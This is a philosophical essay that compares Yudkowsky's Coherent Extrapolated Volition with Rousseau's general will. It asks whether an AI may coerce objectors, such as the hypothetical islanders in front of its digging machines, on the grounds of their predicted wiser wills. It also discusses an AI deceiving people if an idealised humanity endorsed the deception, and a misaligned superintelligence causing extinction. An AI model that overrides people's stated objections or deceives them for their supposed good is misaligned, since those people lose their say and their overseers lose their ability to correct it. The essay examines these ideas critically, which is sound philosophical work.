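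Yudkowsky's reasons for the human rule support a better argument. He says that people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wills, and that evolution has left them too eager to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". A machine that predicted Fred accurately and had no urge to meddle would have neither fault, so neither reason would apply if it overruled him. Exempting it from the rule would still require evidence, since Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing until one sees that it works better than oneself.

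This argument succeeds only if Fred's refusal matters only because other people may be wrong about him, and it probably matters for another reason too. Suppose Fred's sister has correctly predicted for thirty years what he would later be glad of. She still may not sell his house over his objection just because he would thank her next spring, since the decision is his to make. Berlin objected to paternalism on similar grounds. If Fred has this right, more accurate predictions do not remove it, and Yudkowsky gives no reason in section 2.2 to think they would.

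"Different precautions" may mean more caution with an AI, since its mistakes could be far larger than a friend's. That reading fits the rule about shutting down and makes the remark easier to accept. But Fred still would not have the final say, because Yudkowsky clearly wants the AI to use medium-distance extrapolations, which by definition Fred would not accept without a long education.

### How much opposition counts

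Even perfectly extrapolated wills may conflict, so the AI needs some way to combine them. In his first set of rules, Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated wills that have little muddle or spread, without strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy, and it decreases as more people actively disagree. The rules favour opponents, because countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

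A simple majority therefore does not decide the matter. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Imagine a town of a hundred people where sixty would mildly like the church bells to stop, but would complain about the silence within a week. Ten people love the bells and always will, and the other thirty don't care. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each of the ten cares six times as much as each of the sixty, the two sides have equal weight. The AI then gives the sixty less weight because their preference is muddled, so the bells keep ringing.

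Yudkowsky also writes that the AI should be slow to say yes and "listen carefully for 'no.'" It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and as people's extrapolated selves grew more distant from who they are now, a "yes" would lose weight faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will adore cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

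The "no" comes from extrapolated wills, so protesters have no promise that the AI will heed them. In the cheesecake example, it comes from selves too remote for living people to understand. It also restrains living people. The AI would stop a man from throwing away his own cheesecake because of a "no" that he never said. Extrapolated opposition holds the AI back only when it concerns something the AI might do; when it concerns something people are doing, the AI steps in.

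Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the initial dynamic did not have to include these rules on coherence and influence. He thought they belonged to the design of a good world to live in, which he had confused with the design of a first procedure for asking people what they want. The initial dynamic might still include them, but only if they did not make it too hard to change. He left the rules in the published paper, followed by the correction, to show that he was still working on the problem.

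Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently strong win might have to be enough to replace the AI's decision procedure entirely, because people can hardly get rid of a rule requiring compromise if they have to compromise over getting rid of it. Rousseau wanted near-unanimity on grave questions, but Yudkowsky worried that requiring it to change how the AI decides would leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

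This worry is reasonable if the first attempt is bad. But a majority that can rewrite the procedure can also change how much the minority's opposition counts, so the ten people who love the bells might lose their protection when they most need it. If the majority stopped listening to them, the ten might find that as hard to reverse as the rule Yudkowsky removed.

Yudkowsky also left another appealing idea out of the required starting design. He suggests that in a good world, the AI would set a few universal background rules and not try to perfect every detail of people's lives. The rules would work like laws of nature rather than legal regulations, and people could learn them all and plan around them. One existing rule of this kind, which he would like to change, is that people grow old, weaken and die. A superintelligence could presumably supply the inflexible laws that Rousseau wished for.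 But Yudkowsky calls such features guesses, and would rather let the extrapolated wills decide whether to have them.

### Screaming now and screaming later

Yudkowsky says that a person's present decision counts in the extrapolation, even if it is only a whim of the moment. But if the person's future self would predictably "shriek in horror" at the result, that prediction may outweigh the decision despite its greater distance.

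Elsewhere Yudkowsky sounds more deferential to people who protest. "If we scream, the rules change," he writes, and adds that they also change now if people would predictably scream later. But Fred might scream now while the AI predicts that he will later be glad. Yudkowsky's description of the AI's "escape hatch" suggests that Fred's scream would then have limited force. The system replaces itself or shuts down if people's extrapolated wills reject it, so a protest works only if people would still object after extrapolation. The same would be true for people who object to a machine predicting them at all. If the AI found that humanity would not want this, the attempt should fail harmlessly, though the AI would have to predict people to find out.

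Yudkowsky does not want the AI to act on predictions of people's wills for ever. He thinks direct voting is a bad idea at first because people's decisions fit their extrapolated wills so poorly. As people learn more and become wiser, their decisions should fit better, and their direct votes could then determine what the AI does. He likes that this needs no special clause, since the same procedure gives present decisions more weight as they become better guides to what people want. Until then, he guesses, people would want the AI to give them "emergency first aid" and time to grow up, but not to do humanity's work for it.

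Parents hand over decisions in a similar way, but in most countries a child gets the vote at a fixed age, whatever her parents think of her opinions. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the vote takes effect as people's decisions come to match what the AI predicts they would want, and the AI makes the comparison. If people grew wiser and still disagreed with the prediction, they would seem immature by this measure. A good extrapolation would change as they grew wiser, so the problem arises only when the AI is wrong about them, which is also when they most need the vote.

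The number of people the AI might overrule in the meantime is also uncertain. Yudkowsky imagines it being 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78 and 82 per cent of people in agreement on some proposition. He thinks this might be enough even for writing the procedure that replaces the first one. About a fifth of the extrapolated wills would then be outside the agreement, but the number of living people who object could be anything from a handful to nearly everyone, since a medium-distance extrapolation may be far from what most people now think.

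"First aid" also suggests a patient who cannot answer. A doctor may treat an unconscious man because she assumes he wants to live. If he wakes up, understands his condition and tells her to stop, she needs a better reason to continue than her confidence that he will be grateful.

### Disagreeing with the result

When a reader asks what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky first replies that arguing with one's own extrapolated will would be silly and even harmful, because it means inventing reasons against a good answer one would otherwise have reached. He is more generous when he imagines disagreeing himself. He says he might have missed something, or might just be ornery enough to find fault with anything. But he adds that his own extrapolated will might differ from humanity's, the extrapolation might be wrong, or another initial dynamic might have worked out differently.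 He says a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would not have the slightest obligation to change his opinions to match it.

Yudkowsky's dissenter may go on thinking that the CEV is mistaken, whereas Rousseau's outvoted citizen has to accept that he himself was wrong. Yudkowsky also wants people to keep making up their own minds so that they will one day be fit to vote, which is partly why he would prefer that the AI not argue with them. Another reason he gives for not being in awe of the CEV is that the AI would look for something good enough across a range of predictions about humanity as a whole. Its choice might therefore not be the best decision of any individual, or even the best vote of any real, adult humanity.

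The retired soldier who refused to pay for the road would probably find this more respectful than Rousseau's answer. But Yudkowsky lets the soldier keep his opinion without saying that the AI would stop because of it, so the AI could still build the road.

The answer also creates a problem that Rousseau does not have. Rousseau's constables can claim that the law has authority over the soldier because he belongs to the assembly that made it. If a CEV has no moral authority, the AI's right to act against him must come from somewhere else. The most likely justifications are that the AI would do people good and that its builders could find no fairer aim to give it. These may be good reasons, but a kind and well-informed despot could also say that he would do people good.

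### What changed in later versions

Yudkowsky and others last edited Arbital's article on CEV, which the forum LessWrong also hosts, in August 2023. The article's biggest change is to postpone CEV. It recommends that the first advanced AI be a "Task AGI", which would do a limited job that removes the immediate danger. CEV might then be a goal for the second AI, and people could agree on it in advance. If advanced AI is twenty years away or less, this plan seems wiser to the editors than attempting CEV straight away.

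The extrapolation has become more ambitious. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal imagined people who knew "more" and thought "faster". In Arbital's summary, they know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and know themselves perfectly. By the 2004 measure, such people might be very distant from anyone alive, but the summary includes no rule for giving more distant wishes less weight.

Arbital's rule for handling disagreement is more modest than its ambitious definition might suggest. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and not interfere with the latter. LessWrong's entry on CEV, last edited in April 2026, quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point: the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wills that cohere, and otherwise keep acceptable options open. If the wills cohere nowhere,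 the builders have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink it. They should not try a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws they could not see.

These rules protect someone whose extrapolated will differs from other people's, but they do much less for someone whose objection disappears when the AI extrapolates their will. If the modelled soldier came to favour the road after further study, the AI would count him as agreeing, even while the real soldier stood in the way of the diggers.

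Arbital also restores some of the weight that the 2004 rules gave to strong opposition. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each participant has limited influence and can use much of it on the issue that matters most to them. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The group would win because the majority barely cared, and if most people cared a great deal, it might use all its influence and still lose.

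The power to block things can also help people who want to harm others. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, pointed out that in Bostrom's original version the bargaining starts from what would happen if a lottery made one participant dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, the other 99 per cent would create heaven for all, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent could therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell, and the others would be better off accepting.

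In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery. He adds that anyone who cannot reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably should not have tried it anyway. A different starting point would remove Cederborg's lottery, but strong opposition would still be hard to weigh. The 2004 rules favoured wishes that are intense, consistent and settled, and a fanatic's wishes may well be all three. Extrapolation might soften him if, like Fred, he wished to hate less. If he did not, the AI would need another way to distinguish a person defending his own life from one who wants to ruin other people's.

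Yudkowsky has since been more concerned that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen aim. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he and his co-authors warn that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They think it would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they want governments to act before anyone builds it. Such an AI would not overrule Fred for the sake of what he would want if he were wiser, because it would not be trying to do what he wanted.

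## Whether the AI would claim that the people it overrules are free

Suppose somebody did learn how to give a superintelligence this aim, and it then acted against Fred while he protested. It would be doing what Yudkowsky proposed, but it would not have to tell Fred that he was free. Rousseau does say this about the man who refuses to obey. He gets there through four other claims, and the AI's builders would need some of those too. Addressed to the person who objects, the full set is:

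1. You have a will that your objection contradicts.
2. That will is your own.
3. A procedure can find out what it is.
4. Other people may rightly use force to carry it out.
5. You remain free when they do.

### Which of these claims Yudkowsky makes

Both writers hold that a person can object to something he also wills. For Rousseau, the refuser's particular will conflicts with his general will, and he adds in II.3 that people always will their own good but "do not always see what that is". Yudkowsky's Fred makes a similar mistake when he asks for the wrong box. But Rousseau's refuser already has the will that is enforced against him, and shows it whenever he complains that his neighbours have not paid. Some of what Yudkowsky calls Fred's will is so far only a prediction, because Fred would have to learn and change before he had it.

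Yudkowsky still insists that Fred's extrapolated will is his own. He writes that the extrapolation must start from "the foothills of your current self", and that nothing can lift it from above. The AI would first consider whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, and only then what his extrapolated will recommends. The standard is therefore Fred's own idea of what makes a person wiser or kinder, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects the builders of secretly imposing theirs. But the AI acts on what humanity's extrapolated wills have in common, and Fred's may be an exception. Rousseau allows no such exception, since he says in IV.2 that the general will is the will of every member.

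Each writer also has a procedure. Rousseau counts votes, and Yudkowsky wants to define the question so precisely that the answer is a "simple fact", which the AI can estimate from a model of people's minds. They disagree more sharply about force. For Rousseau, the undertaking to compel refusers makes all the other undertakings legitimate. Yudkowsky does not know whether the AI's force would be legitimate. When a reader, Christian Rovner, objected that it didn't sound right for a CEV to coerce individuals, Yudkowsky replied that if libertarians are correct, he is wrong to design a first procedure that allows coercion. He had once ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but was no longer sure.

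Yudkowsky would allow coercion in the meantime because he thinks the opposite choice is irreversible. An AI that starts from everyone's combined will can later let individuals go their own way, but one that starts by following each individual's will separately cannot go back, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent. His example is a six-month-old, who has no wish to become an adult human. An AI that followed only the infant's own extrapolated will might turn it into something very strange, whatever its parents wanted. This is a fair argument against leaving every mind entirely to itself, but a much weaker one against a rule protecting adults who understand a proposal and refuse it. Yudkowsky could object, though, that the builders would then be permanently deciding who counts as an adult.

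Yudkowsky never claims that Fred would remain free. When Rovner complains of coercion, he does not reply that nobody can coerce a person into what that person really wants. He comes closest when he writes about humanity as a whole, counting it as an advantage that humankind would stay in charge of its own destiny. When another reader, Samantha Atkins, objects that the AI would be a solution from outside, he calls it humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level". The people he mentions are the programmers and the donors who paid them, so the level would have to be highly abstract. Even if humanity did govern itself through the AI, the AI could still obstruct Fred, just as a democracy can coerce its citizens.

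### Other comparisons of the general will with AI

In a 2014 online discussion of quotations from *The Social Contract*, one commenter wrote that Rousseau's sovereignty *is* the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, absolute and indivisible but not located in any individual. Another commenter mentioned computer scientist Nick Szabo's argument that sovereignty is a totalitarian idea. The first commenter agreed and concluded that an AI of the kind Yudkowsky's supporters want would be a totalitarian absolute ruler. Rousseau warns in IV.6 against making political institutions so strong that nobody can suspend them, and the commenter thought this AI would be that strong. He added that the only alternative was supposed to be an unfriendly superintelligence.

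Equating the two ideas helps with the first three claims, though it leaves out that Rousseau's sovereign has to meet and vote. The charge of totalitarianism, however, concerns how much power the AI has, and a ruler can have absolute power and be frank about it, as Hobbes's sovereign is. So the exchange gives a reason to fear the AI, but not to think that it would call its subjects free.

Most academic comparisons with Rousseau are about current AI systems. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats the general will as a problem of combining preferences. It cites Rousseau's point that a majority vote over what each person wants may not give the group a coherent direction. That point concerns only how to find the common will.

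*Beyond Personhood* (2024) comes closer to the question of force. It draws on Rousseau to argue that an AI's combination of people's values is legitimate only if they actively accept the result. On this reading, a person's original preferences matter less than whether he later commits himself to the general will, and citizens are "not just data generators" for it. A CEV would fall short of that standard from the start, because it would only predict that people would accept the result.

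### A hundred islanders and a marsh

Imagine an island of a hundred adults with a marsh where malarial mosquitoes breed. Sixty of them want the AI to drain it and forty object. The AI extrapolates all hundred wills and finds that the sixty would still want the marsh drained, thirty of the forty would now agree, and ten would still object. Suppose the ninety care enough to satisfy whatever rule the AI uses to protect strong minorities. The AI sends its digging machines, and all forty objectors stand in front of them. If the islanders had required a two-thirds majority for something this serious, the sixty would have been seven votes short.

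The AI can tell the thirty objectors that their own extrapolated wills agree with it, but how much this means depends on why they object. Eighteen wrongly think that draining the marsh will dry up their wells, which draw on a separate layer of water. They would agree to the drainage after an hour with a map and a test bore. The other twelve already know the wells are safe. They love the marsh and don't want a machine remaking their island. Their extrapolated selves favour drainage only after fifty simulated years, in which they grow less attached to the view of the marsh and more worried about other people's children.

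Berlin allows someone who knows better than others to claim, at most, that they would stop resisting if they were as rational and wise as he is. If its predictions are right, the AI could truthfully say this to all thirty. It would commit Berlin's "monstrous impersonation" only if it also said that they had already chosen drainage and that nobody was forcing them. Yudkowsky's proposal does not require it to say so.

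The AI's way of counting is more troubling. Its 90 per cent agreement consists of sixty people who agree and thirty who object but whose extrapolated wills agree. The AI counts those thirty as supporters even while they are standing in front of its machines. A defender could reply that the AI uses the count to decide what to do, not to claim that anyone has consented. That is true, but Berlin also feared that a ruler who claimed to know people's real wishes could ignore their protests, and the AI could come close to doing that without lying.

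Plamenatz's test is whether a person has adopted the rule and agreed that others may hold him to it. None of the thirty has done this. The eighteen come closer than the twelve, because they want working wells and healthy families and would get both. One of them would pass if he had told his neighbours last year to go ahead without him whenever he was mistaken about the wells.

Even the wiser selves of the eighteen may approve of draining the marsh but not of using force to do it. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people's wills in the way they would wish, so it ought to ask whether they would approve of the force too. Some would probably answer that the digging could have waited until somebody had shown them the map. It is easiest to believe that the AI is following people's own will when an explanation would be enough to persuade them, but then there is usually little excuse for force.

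The ten who still object have family graves beside the marsh. They accept everything the doctors say about malaria, but would rather sleep under nets than let the machines disturb the dead. The AI can't tell them that their extrapolated wills agree with the plan, because it has just found that they don't. It also can't tell them, as Rousseau tells the outvoted citizen, that they were mistaken about their own will. It can only tell them that sixty people disagree with them and that it predicts thirty others would too.

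The AI would pass Berlin's test of honesty if it admitted to coercing these ten, but it would fail Plamenatz's test because it would not be helping them keep any rule of their own. Plamenatz might accept lawful punishment if the ten belonged on equal terms to an assembly that had decided to drain the marsh, but no assembly met. Yudkowsky considers that he might find himself in a group like this. He writes that turning out to be one of a libertarian 5 per cent, and having thrown away the chance to free humanity, would be "Better than being dead." That is a serious reason when the alternative is human extinction, but a poor reason for draining a marsh if nets would work nearly as well.

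In practice, the AI might not know which objectors would change their minds. Yudkowsky thinks it may be possible to predict what a whole population would want much more reliably than what any one member would. The AI could then be confident that about thirty of the forty would change their minds, but be unable to identify which thirty. Before moving an objector out of the way, it could tell him only that there was a three-in-four chance that his own will agreed.

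One of the sixty supporters, a schoolteacher, is happy for the AI to drain the marsh but objects to it building a model of her mind and treating the output as her will. If the AI leaves her out, she loses her say. If it extrapolates her will and finds that she would not mind being modeled, it has used the method she rejects to justify using that method. If it finds that she would still mind, it has already done what she objected to. Yudkowsky's safeguard, that the AI should shut down if humanity would not want it to predict people, protects her only if enough others share her view.

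Under Plamenatz's test, the schoolteacher's neighbours could hold her to a share of the work if she had agreed to it, but not to whatever the model produced next. To satisfy Berlin, the AI would have to present the model's output as its own estimate, not as her vote.

Rousseau takes an objection like the schoolteacher's more seriously than Yudkowsky does. In I.5 he asks how "a hundred men who wish for a master" could have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He concludes that majority voting must rest on an earlier unanimous agreement. Those who refuse that agreement stay outside it, so she could in principle decline to join his republic. Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to agree to the extrapolation before it begins, and she could not stay outside the reach of an AI that acts for all of humanity.

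### Whether a wiser self speaks for the actual one

The twelve islanders who would need fifty years to agree with the AI might say that the person who agrees is not really them. Philosophers were arguing about this before Yudkowsky wrote. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to pursue if he were fully informed and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains that such theories treat the better-informed self as an "Ideal Advisor".

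Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997) reports in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that Rosati denies that the judgments of our fully informed selves have authority for us. One of her reasons is that people's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with their present motives, and a theory that starts from those motives cannot deal with this properly. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives.

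Yudkowsky's proposal contains much the same reply, since the AI would model people as more like those they wish they were. This works well for Fred, who wishes to hate less, but it works for the twelve only if they wish to care less about the marsh. If they are proud of loving it, the AI's prediction has moved away from their ideals. That would conflict with an idea described in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that the ends by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to her.

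David Sobel, who criticised theories like Railton's in 1994, doubts that one adviser could appreciate every life a person might lead. Some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. An adviser who remembers a hundred cities may be unable to feel what an island means to someone who has never left it. Sobel also worries that the adviser might find the actual person's life so poor by comparison that it would recommend death. A reader's comment under Arbital's article on CEV suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This seems sensible, but the people imagined in the article know everything the AI knows.

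It can also be hard to tell what a person values for its own sake. The LessWrong discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* has a variation on Fred's boxes in which people value blue boxes without knowing about any diamond, perhaps because their ancestors could always exchange a blue box for food at a jeweller's. One participant thinks the purpose of extrapolation is to untangle such values. Another thinks it would be wrong for an AI to promote extrapolated values that conflict with people's actual ones. The islanders may have first loved the marsh because it fed them, but that need not be why they love it now.

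If the AI solved all these problems and predicted perfectly what the twelve would come to think, it would be an excellent adviser, but people are entitled to ignore good advice. Railton's theory defines what would be good for Lonnie without giving anyone the right to take away his milk.

### Whether "you would have agreed" justifies force

The AI could still argue that going ahead is fair because the twelve would have agreed. In *The Original Position* (1973), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised a similar argument by John Rawls. Rawls had derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

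Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first may say that the second would have agreed to this rule before the game, but he is only pointing out that the rule is fair, and the imagined agreement doesn't make it fairer. Similarly, if the AI tells the twelve that they would agree in fifty years, they can ask what would persuade them. The answer may be that children will otherwise die of malaria. That is a strong reason, but the AI could have given it without mentioning their extrapolated wills.

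Another of Dworkin's examples counts less against Yudkowsky. A man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and Dworkin says no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Rawls's imaginary people know less than real people do, just as the man knew less on Monday. The extrapolated islanders know more than the real ones, so their agreement is at least some evidence that drainage is a good idea. But it is only evidence about the marsh, and the real islanders may examine that evidence and reject it.

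Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient, whose will already inclined towards the treatment and who lost nothing by not being asked. That exception does not cover the forty islanders, who are awake and have told the AI that they object.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, thinks philosophers have made too much of this criticism, which she calls "the standard indictment". Hypothetical agreement does not bind people as a promise would, but this is no objection to a theory of moral duties, because a duty such as not harming others applies to people whether or not they have agreed to it. She argues that hypothetical consent can also justify political principles, given a certain view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' obligations.

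Stark's argument might help Yudkowsky, who wants the AI's aim to be fair but does not claim that anyone must defer to it. However, she defends abstract principles, such as one that permits private property, and a decision to remove particular people from a particular marsh needs more justification than that. She also warns that the imagined people must not be so idealised that their rules no longer apply to actual people. This is a real danger if the imagined people know everything a superintelligence knows. Rousseau needs her argument less, because she counts him among the theorists who rely on actual consent.

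David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), also defends hypothetical consent, and separates two things people may mean by autonomy. "Nonalienation" is roughly living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and "sovereignty" is having the decision be one's own to make. Draining the marsh would fit the commitments of the eighteen who fear for their wells, but it would still take the decision away from them. For the ten with family graves, it would also go against their commitments. An accurate extrapolation might help the AI respect people's commitments, but it cannot give them sovereignty. Predicting someone's choice does not let that person choose, whereas Rousseau's citizens at least have a vote.

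### What leaving out the claim of freedom changes

An AI that admits to coercing the ten can count their loss of freedom as a harm. Yudkowsky says the first procedure would take account of people's "wish for freedom", so this harm could be a reason to buy nets and leave the marsh alone. If the AI defined the ten as free whenever it carried out the common will, it would have no loss to weigh. In this respect Yudkowsky's proposal is more honest than Rousseau's sentence and probably safer.

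Rousseau could not drop the claim that the refuser is free as easily as the AI could. His contract was supposed to leave each member as free as before, so it fails by its own test if the refuser loses his freedom. But Rousseau can also tell the refuser that he promised to obey, that he had a vote, and that his neighbours must pay the same tax, while the AI can say none of this to the ten people it overrules.

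If the ten are not free while a machine lifts them aside, telling them that they are would not justify forcing them, so Yudkowsky loses no justification by dropping the claim of freedom. The ten need to be given a different reason, and the best one is probably that mosquitoes from the marsh infect their neighbours' children. Governments give reasons like this when they quarantine people, and they do not have to pretend that the patients want to stay indoors. The reason may well be good enough, but it does not depend on what the ten would want if they were wiser.

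Although Yudkowsky does not say that the people the AI overrules are free, the AI might still tell them that they are. He would prefer it not to argue with people at all, but what it told them would depend on humanity's extrapolated wills. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so the AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. The paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty, that even extrapolated wishes could not override. Without an honesty requirement, the AI might tell the ten islanders that they had been free all along if the other islanders' extrapolated wills favoured sparing them distress.

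## Whether a people's will can be found without asking the people

The forty islanders who object to draining the marsh might at least ask for a vote. Suppose the AI replies that a vote would waste an afternoon, because it can predict every ballot and has never been wrong. It has already predicted that drainage would win by sixty to forty today, and by ninety to ten after fifty years of learning and thought. What would the islanders add by voting?

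Rousseau gives several reasons why a people must do its own voting. Some of them depend on how badly human beings know one another's wills and would no longer apply if a machine knew those wills accurately enough, but others would hold even if the machine were perfectly accurate.

### What Rousseau asks of a vote

In II.1 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that a people can hand over power but not will. It can appoint officials to carry out its laws, but nobody else can decide for it what the laws should be. One reason is that a man's will may agree with the general will on some point, but it leans towards his own advantage, so the agreement cannot last. Even if it did, this would be luck, and nobody could guarantee that it would continue. That is a good reason not to hand a people's will to a king, but a weaker one against handing it to an AI that has no advantage of its own to seek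 and was designed to agree with people, because if its builders succeeded, the agreement would not be luck.

Rousseau has another reason, which does not depend on reliability. A people can say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but it cannot say that it will also will whatever he wills tomorrow, because Rousseau thinks it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. The islanders could study the AI's plan for the marsh and adopt it. But if they adopted in advance every plan it would ever produce, they would be agreeing to things they had not considered. For Rousseau, a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people, however good its orders are.

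Rousseau does allow that the commands of rulers can pass for the general will, so long as the people are free to oppose them and do not. In III.11 he explains the authority of old laws in the same way, since a people that could repeal a law on any day confirms it by leaving it alone. An AI could perhaps act unless the islanders objected, and treat their silence as consent, but only if objecting would make a difference. In III.18 Rousseau describes rulers who prevent assemblies and then claim the support of everyone who has kept quiet. Yudkowsky's AI need not forbid anybody to speak, but if it would go ahead whatever people said, their silence would be very weak evidence of consent. The islanders have not been silent in any case, since forty people are standing in front of the machines.

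A prediction comes closer to satisfying the rule in II.2 that every vote must be counted. The AI could include people who are bedridden, in prison or never at meetings, as well as women, whom Rousseau left out. It might therefore follow this rule more closely than any assembly he knew.

But this is true only of the sixty–forty forecast. The twelve islanders who love the marsh would vote no today, and in the other forecast the AI counts them as yes votes. An election official who corrected ballots before counting them, even wisely, would not have counted every vote. So a forecast of how people would actually vote could meet the rule in II.2, but an extrapolation of how they ought to vote by their own better judgment could not.

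Yudkowsky's AI is closer to the superior intelligence Rousseau describes in II.7 than to the assembly. Rousseau says that finding the best rules for a people would take an intelligence that saw all human passions without feeling any of them. It would know our nature thoroughly but not share it, and it would be willing to concern itself with us even though its happiness did not depend on ours. He concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws". The legislator is the closest a human being can come to such an intelligence.

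But the legislator has no right to enact his proposals, because only a free vote gives any "assurance" that they agree with the general will. The people cannot give him that right even if they want to. Rousseau approvingly quotes the decemvirs, ten officials who drew up laws for Rome, as telling the Romans that none of the decemvirs' proposals could become law without the people's consent.

A machine's perfect record could give the islanders "assurance" only if they knew it was perfect, and they can know that only by holding votes and comparing the results with its forecasts. An AI that replaced voting would stop producing the evidence that it could be trusted to replace voting. The islanders could hold an occasional real vote as a check, but this would test only the forecast of what they think today.

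### People who never joined

The founding compact comes before any of these votes, and those who refuse it are left as foreigners. This is because Rousseau holds that nobody may make a man subject without his consent "under any pretext whatsoever".

The AI might predict that every islander would accept its authority if they knew more. This prediction cannot replace the compact, because it would justify one estimate of their wills with another. Moreover, Rousseau calls joining a state the most voluntary of all acts, and a person has not done something voluntarily just because they would have done it if they knew more.

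Yudkowsky includes everybody from the start, so his proposal has no foreigners. In one way this is generous, because nobody loses a share of the benefits by objecting at the start. But it also includes the schoolteacher who objected to the AI modelling her mind, though she never agreed to join and cannot leave.

Rousseau's foreigners are still subjects if they stay in the state's territory, so their only protection is the chance to leave. That is not much for someone with a farm and four children, but it is more than the schoolteacher has. Rousseau also argues in I.4 that a father cannot give away his children's liberty irrevocably, and that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if each generation were able to accept or reject it. Yudkowsky's first procedure may not give later generations that choice, because it starts from the wishes of people alive when it runs. Those people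 might well choose rules that let later generations think again, but the starting design doesn't require them to.

### Whether the vote finds the general will or makes it

All this assumes that voting is essential to the general will, and interpreters of Rousseau disagree about that. In a 2012 article, Christopher Bertram distinguished a democratic conception, on which the general will is what citizens decide when they follow the right procedure, from a transcendent one, on which it is what they should choose, whether or not they do. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) places Talmon in the transcendent group because he compared the general will to a mathematical truth. It also includes Jon Mandle, who takes the general will to be the hypothetical outcome of an idealised assembly.

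Mandle's version is very close to what Yudkowsky proposes. If Mandle is right, an AI that worked out what an idealised humanity would agree on could claim to have found humanity's general will. On the democratic conception, the AI would have found something else, though possibly something very good.

Rousseau's words support both conceptions. He gives nobody the power to strike down a law because it is unjust, which favours the democratic one. But he also tells the outvoted citizen that if his opinion had won, he would not have got what he willed. Bertram objected that if the citizen's opinion had won, the vote would have shown that it was the general will. Rousseau's remark therefore makes sense only if the general will exists before the vote and the vote can fail to identify it.

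*Three General Wills in Rousseau* tries to explain the tension by separating three things that Rousseau calls the general will. A group's implicit general will is whatever would serve the good its members share. An assembly's declared general will is the one it expresses by voting. A citizen's personal general will is his own will for the common good.

The article gives the example of a people that needs a turnpike. Every citizen would like to use the road without paying, but also wants the cost shared fairly. If Jones proposes that she alone travel free, the others vote her down, and they do the same to Perez. These wishes for exemption cancel out, leaving the wish for fair sharing. The article uses this example to interpret II.3, where Rousseau says that if one takes away the pluses and minuses that cancel out, the general will is what is left. In principle, someone who could see into every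 citizen's mind could work out the general will without calling a meeting.

In the *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), Rousseau wrote as if a ruler could do something like this. He says that an assembly is rarely necessary when the government means well, and that leaders who are just can be sure of following the general will. He also says the whole human race, "the large town of the world", has a general will, although it could never assemble. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* finds only the implicit will in this work. The *Discourse* is the best precedent for CEV in Rousseau, since it allows for a will of all humanity that someone else can carry out without asking people.

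Rousseau later gave up this view. The Geneva Manuscript rejects the idea of a general society of mankind, and when he revised that draft for publication he cut several long passages in which people could know the general will without deliberating. According to the article, by 1762 he held that a law was legitimate only if citizens had declared it, drawing on their personal general wills. David Lay Williams, however, takes the 1755 work as Rousseau's considered view, and Robert Derathé suggested that Rousseau says little about citizens there because his subject is government, not sovereignty. If either is right, Rousseau moved less far from CEV than the article suggests.

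Whether a superintelligence could have sent Rousseau back to his earlier view depends on why he changed his mind. The article says that the implicit will cannot be made explicit, because no citizen has the omniscience to work it out and no voting method could reliably express it. A superintelligence might overcome those obstacles. But the article also gives voting a role in forming citizens' wills. When citizens hear one another's opinions and see how the count comes out, they learn what is good for people unlike themselves, and they judge differently next time.

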